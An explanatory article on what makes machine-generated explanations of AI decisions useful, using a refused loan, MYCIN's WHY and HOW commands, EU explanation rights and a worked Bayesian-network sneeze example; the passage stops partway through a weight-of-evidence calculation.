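# Machine-generated explanations of AI decisions: what makes them useful to the people who receive them

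## What an explanation of an AI decision is

An explanation of an AI decision is information a person receives about why an AI system produced a particular output, or about how the system works in general. Programs that diagnose illnesses, score loan applications or check claims in the news can give explanations along with their answers. Researchers have studied since the 1970s how to produce explanations and whether they help the people who receive them.

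Suppose a bank uses an AI system to assess loan applications, and the system returns "refuse" for one of them. The applicant asks why because she wants to know whether the bank has made a mistake and what she could change before she applies again. The loan officer who has to sign the refusal also asks why, but he needs to know whether to accept the output or overrule it. An answer that helps one of them may be useless to the other. They also differ in what they know, since the officer is a domain expert, who knows lending but not necessarily the AI method, and the applicant is a lay user, with special knowledge of neither.

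*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017), a survey of what philosophers and psychologists have learned about explanation, starts from the philosopher David Lewis's view that to explain an event is "to provide some information about its causal history". On that view, a list of causes becomes an explanation only when somebody conveys it to somebody else. *A review of explanation methods for Bayesian networks* (Lacave and Díez, 2002) defines explaining as setting something out so that the receiver understands it, and so knows more than before, and also finds it satisfactory, in that it meets her expectations. An explanation can easily meet one of these conditions without the other.

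### What there is to explain

Lacave and Díez, writing about Bayesian networks, sort explanations by what they explain: the evidence, the model or the reasoning. A Bayesian network is a graph of variables with conditional probabilities that a program can use to compute the probability of any variable given the observed values. An observed value, such as "the patient has a fever", is called a finding, and the findings together are the evidence.

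Explaining the evidence means working out which unobserved causes best account for it. *A Taxonomy of Explainable Bayesian Networks* (Derks and de Waal, 2021) uses the example of a patient who is short of breath. Bronchitis, lung cancer or tuberculosis could be the cause, and in the paper's network the most probable full account is that he smokes and has bronchitis. At the bank, the evidence might be three missed payments, and the possible causes might be a lost job or too many other debts. This kind of explanation is about the patient or the applicant and hardly about the program. In a diagnostic system it is the diagnosis itself, so *A review of explanation methods for heuristic expert systems* (Lacave and Díez, 2004) does not count it as an explanation facility in the older rule-based programs.

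An explanation of the model describes what the system contains before anyone enters a case, for example that smoking raises the probability of both lung cancer and bronchitis, or that missed payments count heavily against an applicant. Students and the people who build and debug the system need this kind of explanation. An explanation of the reasoning describes how the system got from particular inputs to a particular output. It can also cover why the system did not reach a conclusion the user expected, or what the output would have been with different inputs. The applicant and the loan officer are asking mainly about the reasoning.

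Derks and de Waal add a fourth object, the decision that the user still has to make. This includes whether the user knows enough to decide now and, if not, what further information to get. A loan officer might well gain more from learning that one more payslip would be enough to decide than from any explanation of the score.

An explanation can address one decision or the system's general behaviour. A bank's system might give most weight to income across all its applicants, but refuse one applicant because of a single unpaid bill. A correct general explanation would then mislead her about her own case.

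Systems also differ in how much they need a separate explanation. Derks and de Waal list linear regression, decision trees and k-nearest neighbours (a method that classifies a case by the most similar known cases) as transparent by design. A clerk can follow a small decision tree from the first question to the verdict. This is impossible with a deep neural network, so researchers apply a separate method afterwards to explain what it did. Miller reserves "interpretability" for the first approach and "explanation" for the second, though he notes that many writers use the words interchangeably. According to Derks and de Waal, more transparent models are usually, but not always, less accurate. Bayesian networks are hard to classify because anyone can inspect every number in one, but most end-users find the inner workings too complicated to follow.

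Four kinds of explanation are common today, and the refused loan can illustrate each.

- A feature attribution gives each input a share of the responsibility for the output: most of it to the missed payments, say, and a little to a short employment record. Where the input is text, the shares go to words, and Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, describes methods that delete or replace a word and measure how far the output moves.
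- A counterfactual explanation states a change to the input that would have changed the output: with £2,000 less debt, the system would have approved the loan.
- An example-based explanation shows similar cases and their outcomes, here earlier applicants with much the same finances and whether they repaid.
- A written rationale gives the reasons in ordinary prose, and today a language model usually produces it.

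### Sounding right, being right and being of use

An explanation can convince its reader and still misdescribe the system. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its output. They describe a system in which one component makes the prediction and another, trained on human-written explanations, generates text to go with it. The text will read well because the second component learned to write such text, but nothing makes it reflect how the first component reached its prediction.

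The difference between a plausible explanation and a faithful one matters to the applicant. Suppose the explanation cites her low income, so she finds a better-paid job, and the bank refuses her again because the score had depended on her postcode all along. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a reason that the judge believes reflects how the model works. They write that an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful may be the worst case here. The judge would be more wary of a clumsy explanation.

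Sun treats utility as a further property of an explanation, defined as whether it helps users do what they set out to do, such as decide more accurately. A faithful explanation is not necessarily useful. For example, a printout of every multiplication inside a neural network would be perfectly faithful, but it would not help a loan officer who has many applications to review.

Trust is a person's attitude towards the system, which researchers usually measure by questionnaire. Reliance is behaviour, which they measure by whether the person follows the system's advice. A loan officer may tell a researcher that he distrusts the system but still sign every refusal, because checking takes time. Following wrong advice is over-reliance, and rejecting right advice is under-reliance. Understanding a system may not increase trust in it, because someone who comes to understand a bad system ought to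 trust it less. Miller nonetheless reports a "running hypothesis" among researchers that transparent systems will let users understand and therefore trust them.

### From MYCIN to language models

One of the first programs with an explanation facility, written by Bleich in 1972, dealt with disorders of the body's acids and salts. Bleich wrote the answers into the code. Lacave and Díez point out that this technique is weak because the programmer has to foresee every question.

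MYCIN, a Stanford program of the 1970s that advised physicians on meningitis and blood infections, drew its explanations from rules that experts had supplied. Under one rule, if an organism is round and Gram-negative (a result of a standard laboratory stain), there is "strongly suggestive evidence", with a strength of 0.8, that it is *Neisseria*. MYCIN's builders recall in *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research* that the explanation facility began as a debugging aid. Edward Shortliffe had added a command that displayed the current rule in the programming language LISP. At the weekly meetings, the group realised that the same rule in English would show a physician why the program was requesting a piece of information. Randall Davis then turned the command into WHY and added a second one, HOW.

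In *Methods for Generating Explanations*, Scott, Clancey and colleagues include a consultation in which a physician questions MYCIN by typing WHY and HOW. When MYCIN asks its fifteenth question, whether the patient caught the infection in hospital, the physician types WHY. MYCIN replies that the answer will help determine the organism's category. It already has three facts about the organism, including that it is Gram-negative and rod-shaped. If the infection also came from outside the hospital, a rule concludes with strength 0.8 that the organism belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, a family of gut bacteria. A second WHY brings up the higher-level goal, which is to use the category to identify the organism. HOW shows where a fact came from. For one of the three facts, MYCIN displays the rule that established it. For the Gram stain, it displays "You said so" and the number of the question the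 physician answered.

The program answered the WHY command by moving up what its builders called a history tree, and the HOW command by moving down it. Each node held a goal, the rules the program had tried for reaching it, and whether each rule had succeeded.

These explanations were faithful because the program was translating the rules it had run. They could also be shallow. *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* describes the problems Clancey found when he tried to teach medical students from them. One rule forbids tetracycline, an antibiotic, for patients under eight, because the drug settles in developing bones and permanently blackens the teeth. MYCIN didn't contain that reason, so a student who typed WHY could get the rule but not the reason for it. She also couldn't learn why the program tried one rule before another, because the sequence depended only on the order in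 which the rules had been entered.

*An Analysis of Physicians' Attitudes* (Teach and Shortliffe, 1981) found that the physicians it surveyed wanted explanations from computer consultants. Of the 146 respondents, 85 had signed up for a course on medical computing at Stanford. The other 61 were Stanford faculty or affiliated physicians, 41 percent of the 149 who were mailed the questionnaire. The respondents rated 15 possible demands on a computer consultant from −2 (unimportant) to +2 (important). The ability to explain its diagnoses and treatment decisions ranked first, at 1.42, and never making an incorrect diagnosis ranked second to last, at −0.45.

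Later writers have relied heavily on this result, which comes from a survey of opinions about systems that most of the respondents had probably never used. Nobody in it accepted or rejected any advice, yet Lacave and Díez call it an experiment which showed that physicians are very reluctant to accept advice from a machine if they do not understand how it was obtained. The sample came from around one university. Teach and Shortliffe warn in a footnote against generalising to the whole profession with certainty, but in their recommendations they see no reason why a national survey would come out very differently. They also advise that a system should justify its advice in terms that are "understandable and persuasive". Persuasive explanations are welcome when the advice is right but do harm when it is wrong, a problem the questionnaire did not address.

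Meanwhile, a flaw had emerged in MYCIN's arithmetic. Each rule carried a certainty factor, a number from −1 to 1 for how much the evidence changes belief in the conclusion. Heckerman analysed the flaw in the 1980s and illustrates it in *The Certainty-Factor Model* (2016) with a story about a Mr Holmes, in which the arithmetic at first gives sensible results. Two neighbours telephone Holmes to say that his burglar alarm is sounding. Their calls support "alarm" with factors of 0.5 and 0.9, which combine to 0.5 + 0.9 − (0.5 × 0.9) = 0.95. The rule from alarm to burglary has a factor of 0.99, so the support for a burglary is 0.95 × 0.99, or about 0.94.

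Then Holmes remembers that an earthquake can set off the alarm, and hears on the radio that there has been one. He is now more certain that the alarm sounded, so the rule raises his belief in a burglary, when it should fall because the earthquake accounts for the noise. This fall in the probability of one cause when another cause of the same effect is found is called explaining away. Adding a rule that lowers belief in a burglary after any earthquake does not fix this, since it would also apply on days when nobody had telephoned. Bayesian networks handle both situations correctly, and they gave the builders of expert systems a sound alternative.

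Lacave and Díez argue that a Bayesian network's inferences are harder to explain than those of a rule-based system, because the network follows the laws of probability and is not designed to imitate human thinking. *Qualitative propagation and scenario-based approaches to explanation of probabilistic reasoning* (Henrion and Druzdzel, 2013), which dates from 1990 but went online much later, argues that builders did not have to choose between "the unreliable and the inexplicable". There was surprisingly little experimental evidence that rules with certainty factors matched human reasoning any better than probabilistic methods did. Henrion and Druzdzel also had people think aloud about a man who starts sneezing in a stranger's house. Most managed explaining away without difficulty, reasoning that paw-prints on the furniture suggest a cat and hence an allergy, which makes a cold less likely.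 They used almost no numbers. Perhaps, then, the logic of a small network is familiar enough, and the difficulty lies in the figures and the number of variables.

Work on explanation slowed after the expert systems and picked up again in the 2010s. DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, launched its Explainable Artificial Intelligence programme in 2016. By then many systems had learned from data and contained no rules that anyone could translate into English. Researchers built methods to probe such models after the fact. Miller complains that they mostly trusted their own intuition about what makes an explanation good, although the people who understand a model best are poorly placed to judge what will help a lay user. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) states that some of the early methods often produce plausible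 explanations that misrepresent the model.

Language models now write their own reasons, either as a rationale or as a chain of thought, a step-by-step text that comes before the answer. A language model generates its rationale as it generates any other text, without the record of executed rules that MYCIN's HOW command retrieved, though on screen the result can look like a much more fluent MYCIN. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (Agarwal et al., 2024) argues that such self-explanations are plausible by default. It also suggests, without showing it, that training a model on people's ratings of its answers may make its explanations less faithful. It adds that most evaluations of these explanations look at plausibility, so an unfaithful explanation that reads well would pass.

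## Deciding what the explanation is for and what it should contain

An explanation of the refused loan should contain what its reader needs for the task at hand. The loan officer needs information he can compare with what he already knows, so that he can check the recommendation. If the explanation shows that the system counted three missed payments from last spring, and his file contains a letter about a long hospital stay, he may have grounds to overrule the recommendation. The applicant, who may want to contest the decision, needs to see which facts about her the bank used, in case one is wrong. A trainee learning to assess loans wants to know why missed payments predict default, and doesn't need to know the quirks of one program. The engineer who maintains the program is looking for those quirks, and would rather read a long, messy explanation than one that leaves them out. The bank's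 lawyer has to show a regulator that the applicant received what the law entitles her to.

An explanation that serves one of these purposes can get in the way of another. Suppose the applicant's credit file contains a default that belongs to a previous tenant of her flat. If she only wants to know how to get the loan next time, a counterfactual explanation should mention things she can change, and it may well be true that the system would have approved her with £2,000 less debt. But she could then pay off the £2,000 without ever learning about the default, which she needed to know about to contest the refusal. An explanation that helps the engineer can also mislead the trainee. Suppose people who applied after midnight repaid less often in the past, and the system uses the hour of the application. The engineer has to know this, but a trainee who takes it as a lesson in lending has learned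 something that may stop being true when customers' habits change.

Besold and Uckelman (2018), in *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations*, include purpose in their definition of an explanation. They write that an algorithm's "no" is a reason for refusing a loan, but explains no more than "Because I said so" does to a child who wants more sweets. For them, a reason counts as an explanation if it is relevant to the purpose of the question, lets the hearer act in a more informed way, and is at least roughly true. For example, if someone asks why a car is red, the wavelengths it reflects are a good answer in a physics lesson, but a friend who knows that the owner prefers other colours wants to hear that the dealer had only red cars left.

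Sometimes nobody needs an explanation. Buijsman's *Why and How Should We Explain AI?* examines four papers which argue that people can trust opaque algorithms, and reach their other goals, without one. He thinks these arguments still leave room for a duty to explain, and the loan case suggests why they might. A low error rate, properly measured, could be enough for the bank to adopt the system, but it would not help an applicant who believes she is one of the errors.

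### What people want when they ask why

Miller's survey of the social sciences has four main findings, and he believes most AI researchers were unaware of them. One is that people ask why one thing happened instead of another, which Miller calls the foil, even when they don't mention the foil. In his example, a program labels a picture "spider" and a user asks why it did not choose "beetle". The program can answer that the animal has eight legs and beetles have six. If the user objects that an octopus can have eight legs too, the leg count no longer helps, and the program has to reply that it classifies only arthropods, the group that includes insects and spiders. The refused applicant may likewise be asking why the bank did not approve her, or why it approved her brother on the same salary. If her brother has missed just as many payments, her missed payments do not explain why the bank treated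 them differently.

People also expect an explanation to include only some of the causes. The causes of any physical event go back to the Big Bang, but most adults can explain to a child why a bouncing ball eventually stops by picking one or two. Miller warns that cognitive biases influence this choice. When an outcome needed both an unusual event and an ordinary background condition, people tend to cite the unusual event. The applicant will therefore expect to hear about her missed payments, not the bank's requirement for a credit check.

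Miller also argues that citing a cause works better than citing a statistic, and that a statistical generalisation leaves people unsatisfied unless they also hear what causes it. An applicant who learns that 60 percent of people with her record default will probably ask why they do. Miller's heading for this finding, "Probabilities probably don't matter", overstates it, since he accepts that truth and likelihood matter in an explanation.

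Finally, he finds that explanation is social. The explainer passes on knowledge in a conversation and adapts it to what she thinks the listener already believes. Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard (2025), in *A Communication-First Account of Explanation*, build a formal theory of causal explanation on this idea. They combine a theory of conversation with the view that explaining means answering questions about what would have happened if things had been different.

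All of this describes how people explain things to each other. Miller argues for applying it to machines partly on the grounds that people assign human traits to artificial agents and so will expect human-style explanations from them. This prediction about users is plausible, but research on human conversation cannot confirm it.

Giving people what they expect also carries a risk, because they are poor judges of their own understanding. The psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate from 1 to 7 how well they understood devices such as zips, locks and helicopters. The ratings started high, fell after people tried to explain step by step how the device worked, and fell further after a test question, such as how a helicopter goes from hovering to forward flight. Hahn and Tešić (2023), in *Argument and Explanation*, describe this "illusion of explanatory depth" as a contender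 for the field's classic finding. Later researchers found the same illusion in users of AI systems, including a system that predicts whether borrowers will default.

An applicant who says everything is clear may therefore be mistaken. Greta Warren and colleagues tested explanations of a system that predicts whether a driver is over the alcohol limit. Some people read counterfactual explanations, for example that John would have been under the limit if he had drunk less. Others read causal ones, for example that he was over it because he drank a lot. The counterfactual group reported more satisfaction and trust, but both kinds of explanation equally improved people's predictions of the system's output.

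Readers may discount the cause they are given if they can think of another. If an AI attributes poor grass growth to weeds, a farmer who knows her soil is bad may decide that the explanation is wrong. Readers also hesitate to accept a conclusion when they think of a condition the explanation omitted. For example, six units of alcohol may put a driver over the limit, but perhaps not if he had just eaten a large meal. An explanation may therefore need to mention the rival causes the system ruled out and the conditions it took into account, which makes it longer.

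People often prefer simple explanations. Tania Lombrozo told participants about a patient with two symptoms, which one disease could explain together or two diseases could explain separately. Participants found the single disease more satisfying, and changed their minds only when given considerable evidence that two diseases were more probable. But the preference depends on the subject. When Zemla and colleagues asked why China's population was rising despite the one-child policy, people preferred explanations with more causes, and seemed to assume that the causes were true even when they were not. A bank could exploit either preference, by giving a single cause for a complicated decision or by adding extra reasons to a poorly justified one.

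### What philosophers require of an explanation

Philosophers have mostly studied explanation in science, and they disagree about what separates an explanation from a mere description (*Scientific Explanation*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). In *Explanation and argument*, Tešić (2020) reviews the main accounts of explanation and asks how well Bayesian networks fit them.

Under Carl Hempel's covering-law account, we explain an event by deducing it from general laws and particular facts. Newton's laws, together with a planet's earlier position and velocity and the masses involved, explain where the planet is now. A bank that refuses everyone with a score below 500 could explain a refusal this way by stating the rule and the applicant's score. But the account also counts some deductions as explanations when they aren't. We can explain the length of a flagpole's shadow by deducing it from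 the pole's height and the sun's position. Deducing the pole's height from its shadow is just as possible, but it doesn't explain why the pole is that high. The account also has trouble with improbable events. Standing in the open during a storm helps explain why lightning struck someone, even though nobody would have predicted the strike.

Causal accounts deal with the flagpole by requiring that an explanation give causes. They then need a way to tell causes from things that merely occur together. A barometer reading B and a storm S are correlated, but for someone who already knows the atmospheric pressure A, the storm adds no information about the reading:

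P(B | A, S) = P(B | A)

Once we know the air pressure, the barometer reading doesn't help us predict the storm. Pressure "screens off" the barometer from the storm, which suggests that neither causes the other. Even with such a test, it can be hard to pick out the cause of an event, because an event can depend on many conditions. Yeast makes dough rise, but only if someone has put the dough in a working oven and paid the electricity bill.

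In his pragmatic account, Bas van Fraassen argued that what counts as an explanation depends on the contrast the questioner has in mind. This contrast is the same idea as Miller's foil. For example, "Why did the dog bury the bone?" needs one answer if the questioner is surprised that the dog buried it rather than some other animal, and another if the questioner is surprised that the dog didn't eat it.

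Philosophers have also listed "explanatory virtues", qualities that make one explanation better than another. Tešić names four as the chief ones:

- explanatory power, which is how much less surprising the explanation makes the event
- unification, or covering many phenomena with one account
- coherence, both within the explanation and with what people already believe
- simplicity, for example in the number of causes.

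According to Zukerman's *A Brief Summary of Explanatory Virtues* (2024), the literature discusses explanatory virtues such as simplicity mainly in connection with inference to the best explanation, where the explanation is a theory that accounts for observations. This limits their use in explaining AI systems. A geologist who does not know what deformed a layer of rock might reasonably treat simplicity as a sign that a theory is true. But an engineer can often examine what a program computed, and if the computation was complicated, simplicity does not make an account of it more likely to be correct. In *Axe the X in XAI*, Páez makes the broader objection that four established accounts of scientific explanation, including Hempel's, do not apply to deep neural networks in the way that they apply to natural phenomena.

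Probability does not settle which explanation is best either, because two different probabilities are relevant. *Defining Explanation in Probabilistic Systems* (2013) points out that philosophers have concentrated on the probability of the event given the explanation, while research on Bayesian networks has concentrated on the probability of the explanation given the event. The two can favour different explanations. In an invented example, malaria causes a fever in 95 percent of cases and a cold does so in 20 percent, but one patient in 10,000 has malaria while one in ten has a cold. The first probability favours malaria, because a fever is more likely with malaria than with a cold. The second favours a cold. The probability that a patient has both a cold and a fever is 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02, and the probability of both malaria and a fever is 0.0001 × 0.95 = 0.000095, so given the fever, a cold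 is about 210 times as probable as malaria.

Tešić concludes that Bayesian networks partly fit the philosophical accounts. Their arrows can point from cause to effect, so a network can represent that the pole explains the shadow and not the reverse. He finds it unclear how a network could account for the contrast a questioner has in mind, or how a program could compute the explanatory virtues.

He therefore also asked people who understand the networks to explain them. Three researchers with 5 to 40 years of experience received 35 questions, 7 of them optional, about four well-known networks with 4 to 18 variables each. A typical question gave some evidence and asked how the probability of another variable changed, and why. Tešić and Hahn (2020), in *Human-Generated Explanations of Inferences in Bayesian Networks*, report that concrete cases quickly moved the discussion from abstract virtues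 to specific targets that a program could imitate. But three people are a very small sample, and they had probably explained these networks before. The questionnaire also collected what experts consider a good explanation, which a lay user may not be able to follow.

### Whether an AI's reasons explain or argue

Hahn and Tešić distinguish explanations from arguments, although both answer the question "why?" with reasons. People typically use an argument to change somebody's belief in a claim that is still uncertain, whereas an explanation can give reasons for something that everybody already accepts. Suppose someone finds nibbled cheese in the kitchen. A mouse would explain the nibbled cheese, but it would be odd to use the mouse to argue that the cheese has been nibbled, because anyone can see that. The nibbled cheese is, however, an argument that there is a mouse. Hahn and Tešić accept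 that the distinction blurs in some cases.

An AI's reasons can be an explanation or an argument, depending on the claim they are supposed to support. When a bank's system refuses someone a loan, nobody disputes that it returned "refuse". An account of how it did so is an explanation, and the main test is whether it is faithful. But the applicant may well dispute that she is likely to default. If the bank cites three missed payments to persuade her, it is making an argument, and the main test is whether those payments are good evidence about her. If the payments were really somebody else's, "because of three missed payments" may still be a faithful explanation of the output, but it is a worthless argument for refusing her. A language model could also write a strong argument for the refusal that has nothing to do with how the system reached it.

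So for an officer who is checking the output, or an applicant who is contesting it, an AI's reasons work mainly as an argument, whatever the bank calls them. For the engineer, they are an explanation. Readers do not reliably keep the two apart. Hahn and Tešić cite research in which giving people an explanation raised their confidence in a claim, and in which people used explanations to support claims when evidence was missing. A faithful explanation of a wrong output could therefore make the output more convincing. Hahn and Tešić recommend that studies of AI explanations ask what *should* convince a rational person, as well as what does. (How reliable the source seems also affects how far its reasons persuade.)

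### What EU law requires

For an applicant in the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) sets a minimum. Article 15(1)(h) lets her ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decision-making, and about its significance and likely consequences for her. Article 22 gives her a right not to be subject to a solely automated decision that has legal or similarly significant effects. Where the law permits such a decision, she can ask for human intervention, give her view and contest the outcome. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that a right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached" appears in Recital 71, and that recitals are not legally binding.

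Scholars have disagreed about what rights these provisions give people. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) describes readings ranging from a very limited right to be informed to a full right to explanation. Selbst and Powles argued in 2017 that this was the wrong question, because the rights together required explanation in practice.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22), a mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit assessment. The EU Court of Justice held on 27 February 2025 that Article 15(1)(h) entitles the customer to a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to the personal data to obtain the result. A plausible rationale that does not describe the procedure the company used would therefore not meet the requirement. A complex formula is not enough,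 and neither is a detailed description of every step. The Court suggested that it might be enough to say how far different personal data would have led to a different result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation. A company that claims a trade secret has to give the information to the authority or court, which then weighs the competing interests.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a separate right to an explanation. It applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The Act's high-risk list includes systems that assess people's creditworthiness, and the decision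 need not be fully automated, so Article 86 can cover a refusal that a loan officer signs. It applies only where other EU law does not already provide the right.

Under the Act as adopted in 2024, Article 86 applies from 2 August 2026. The EU has since postponed the main duties for high-risk systems of this kind to 2 December 2027, so a bank might argue that the article does not yet apply to its credit scoring.

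An explanation can meet the legal minimum and still not be useful. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* credits Edwards and Veale with identifying a problem that no statute solves: even a correct attribution means little to someone who cannot act on it, for example by challenging the decision or having an error corrected.

### A checklist of ten properties

Lacave and Díez developed ten properties for comparing explanation methods for Bayesian networks. They group the properties by content (what to explain), communication (how to present it) and adaptation (whom it is for). Most of them also work as design decisions for other systems. The last column of the table applies them to the refused applicant.

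| Group | Property | Options | A reasonable choice for the applicant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content | Focus | Evidence, model or reasoning | Reasoning, from her data to "refuse" |
| Content | Purpose | Description or comprehension | Comprehension of how each fact affected the result |
| Content | Level | Micro (one variable and its neighbours) or macro (main lines of reasoning) | Macro |
| Content | Causality | Causal or non-causal | Causal only where the model supports it |
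| Communication | Interaction | Menu, predefined questions or dialogue | Dialogue, so that she can state her foil |
| Communication | Display | Text, graphics or multimedia | Text that she can keep and quote |
| Communication | Probability | Numbers, words or both | Both |
| Adaptation | Knowledge of the subject | No user model, a scale or a model that changes with the user | At least a scale, with her at the novice end |
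| Adaptation | Knowledge of the reasoning method | The same three options | Assume that she has none |
| Adaptation | Level of detail | Fixed, threshold or automatic | Threshold, with more detail on request |

With a threshold, the system gives each item an importance score and displays only the items that score above a certain value. The user can lower the value to see more, so the amount of detail can vary even if the system has no model of the user's knowledge. Systems that sort users into novices and experts generally ask them to classify themselves at the start.

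The checklist's "Purpose" entry covers only whether the explanation describes something or helps someone understand it, and leaves out what the person wants to do afterwards. The checklist also has no entry for faithfulness. That omission was less serious in 2002 for a Bayesian network, whose calculations anyone can inspect, than it would be for a deep neural network or a language model that writes its own rationale.

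### Requirements that conflict

A complete explanation is rarely short. Suppose a feature attribution takes 40 points off the applicant's score for missed payments, 15 for debt, and 5 for each of eight smaller factors. An explanation that names only missed payments and debt suits people's preference for a few causes, but it leaves out 40 of the 95 points, as many as she lost for missed payments. An engineer needs the full list, while the applicant could get the two main causes, the combined effect of the other eight, and a way to see each of those eight. She would then know that dealing with the two main causes might not be enough.

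A faithful explanation can also be harder to understand. Besold and Uckelman allow an explanation to be only approximately true, which seems sensible for lay users but leaves open how rough the approximation can be. One test is whether the simplified version would lead the person to act differently from the full one. "Your debt was too high" is accurate enough if any reduction in debt would have improved her score, but not if the system penalises debt only in combination with a short employment record, because then she might do better to wait six months before applying again. This test requires knowing how the system behaves, which for a learned model has to be tested separately.

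The preference for causes creates a further problem when a system relies on correlations. In the case of the midnight applications, the applicant would have received a higher score if she had entered the same data at noon, but it does not follow that applying at night makes anyone less able to repay. "The system gave you a lower score because you applied at 1 a.m." correctly states a cause of the program's output, whereas nothing in the model supports the claim that people who apply at night are in financial trouble. That claim may well satisfy the applicant more, but the plain statement would be more useful if she wants to contest the decision, since she can object that the hour should not count.

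Bayesian networks can invite the same mistake, because people readily take an arrow to mean a cause. Lacave and Díez point out that, mathematically, a network represents only probabilistic dependencies and independencies. With two variables A and B, the joint probability is the same whichever way the arrow points:

P(A, B) = P(A) × P(B | A) = P(B) × P(A | B)

A network with an arrow from debt to missed payments can therefore give exactly the same probabilities as one with an arrow from missed payments to debt. To decide which arrow shows the cause, the builder needs knowledge beyond these probabilities, such as which came first. Lacave and Díez note that users understand causal networks more easily, and that these networks can predict the effects of actions as well as of observations. But if the builder chose the arrows only to fit the data, a program that turns them into sentences should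 write that debt and missed payments tend to occur together, and avoid the word "because".

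## Turning a Bayesian network's conclusion into an explanation

In the graph of a Bayesian network, each node is a variable, and arrows connect some of the nodes without ever leading from a node back to itself. The nodes that send an arrow to a variable are its parents. Each variable has a table that gives its probability for every combination of its parents' values, or just a prior probability if it has no parents. Multiplying one entry from each table gives the probability of any complete state of affairs:

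P(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = P(x₁ | parents of x₁) × P(x₂ | parents of x₂) × … × P(xₙ | parents of xₙ)

A program computes all of a Bayesian network's results from products of the probabilities in its tables. The reasoning is explicit, and it is correct if the tables are, so an engineer can test an explanation of a result by running the network again.

People still find the results hard to follow. Hennessy, Bugarín and Reiter (2020), in *Explaining Bayesian Networks in Natural Language*, point out that information can travel against the arrows, as when a symptom changes the probability of a disease although the arrow runs from disease to symptom. A new finding can also create or remove a dependence between two other variables. Butz, Hommersom and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Usefulness of Counterfactual Explanations from Bayesian Networks*, cite explaining away as one reason these networks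 are counter-intuitive. In explaining away, two unrelated causes become dependent once someone observes their common effect.

### One sneeze and its possible causes

A small network, adapted from an example by Henrion and Druzdzel, is enough to compare the methods. Harry starts sneezing in a stranger's house. He might have a cold, with a prior probability of 0.08, or an allergy, with a prior of 0.10 (a figure chosen here for illustration). Each has a strength of 0.9, meaning that on its own it makes him sneeze nine times out of ten. Other causes, such as dust, make him sneeze with a probability of 0.1.

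The network assumes that the causes act independently, so Harry avoids sneezing only if every cause present fails to make him sneeze. If he has both a cold and an allergy, the probability of this is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.009, so he sneezes with a probability of 0.991. Such a table is called a leaky noisy-OR, where the "leak" is the dust and anything else outside the model. For ten possible causes, the builder would have to specify 1,024 probabilities in a full table, but only ten strengths and a leak in a leaky noisy-OR.

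| Cold | Allergy | Prior probability | Probability of sneezing | Product | Share once Harry sneezes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 0.008 | 0.991 | 0.00793 | 3.3% |
| Yes | No | 0.072 | 0.91 | 0.06552 | 27.3% |
| No | Yes | 0.092 | 0.91 | 0.08372 | 34.9% |
| No | No | 0.828 | 0.1 | 0.08280 | 34.5% |

Before Harry sneezes, the probability of a cold is 8 percent. Afterwards it is 3.3 + 27.3 = 30.6 percent. If he then learns that he has the allergy, only the two rows with an allergy remain, and the probability of a cold falls to 0.00793 / (0.00793 + 0.08372), or 8.7 percent. This effect is called explaining away. Harry might well ask why his sneezing is no longer much reason to suspect a cold.

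Lacave and Díez illustrate how a program could describe such a network in words, and one of their sample sentences is "Given sneezing, cold and allergy are independent." The table shows that this is false. If it were true, learning about the allergy would have left the probability of a cold at 30.6 percent. The sentence would be correct for a man who is not sneezing, because in a noisy-OR the causes stay independent when the effect is absent.

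### Naming the most probable causes

The oldest approach treats the diagnosis itself as the explanation. A program looks for the most probable explanation, the combination of values for all the unobserved variables that has the highest probability given the findings. Yuan, Lim and Lu (2011) count this among the principled ways to explain evidence with a Bayesian network. For Harry's sneeze, the most probable explanation is an allergy and no cold, the third row of the table.

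Harry probably does not have an allergy, even though the most probable combination includes one. That combination has a probability of only 34.9 percent, and the probability of an allergy, with or without a cold, is 38.2 percent. If the program looked for the most probable value of the allergy variable alone, it would answer "no allergy". The explanation can therefore depend on which variables the builder asks about.

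The second most probable combination, at 34.5 percent, is that Harry has neither a cold nor an allergy. Judea Pearl's original 1988 method could find only the two most probable combinations. For Harry, it would leave out the cold, despite its 30.6 percent probability. Lacave and Díez consider the method adequate only when the top two are much more probable than the rest.

This gets worse in larger networks, because a complete combination has to include a value for every variable. Suppose the network had five more variables unrelated to sneezing, each with one value that is 80 percent probable. The most probable combination would then have a probability of 0.349 × 0.8⁵, or about 11 percent. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to leave variables out. They can drop a variable if it barely changes the probability of the findings. They can also report only unusual values, so that a doctor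 does not have to read that the patient has no meningitis, malaria or broken leg.

Even a carefully shortened list of causes does not explain why one combination ranks above another. To understand that, Harry needs to know how each finding affected the result.

### Adding up the weight of each finding

The statistician I. J. Good proposed measuring the effect of a finding by its weight of evidence, the logarithm of how much more probable the finding is if a hypothesis is true than if it is false:

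W(H : e) = log [ P(e | H) / P(e | not H) ]

Harry sneezes with a probability of 0.918 if he has a cold and 0.181 if he does not. The natural logarithm of 0.918 / 0.181 is 1.62, so sneezing has a weight of +1.62 in favour of a cold. Because the weights are logarithms, the program can add them. It starts with the logarithm of the prior odds, ln(0.08 / 0.92) = −2.44, and adds the weight of each finding.

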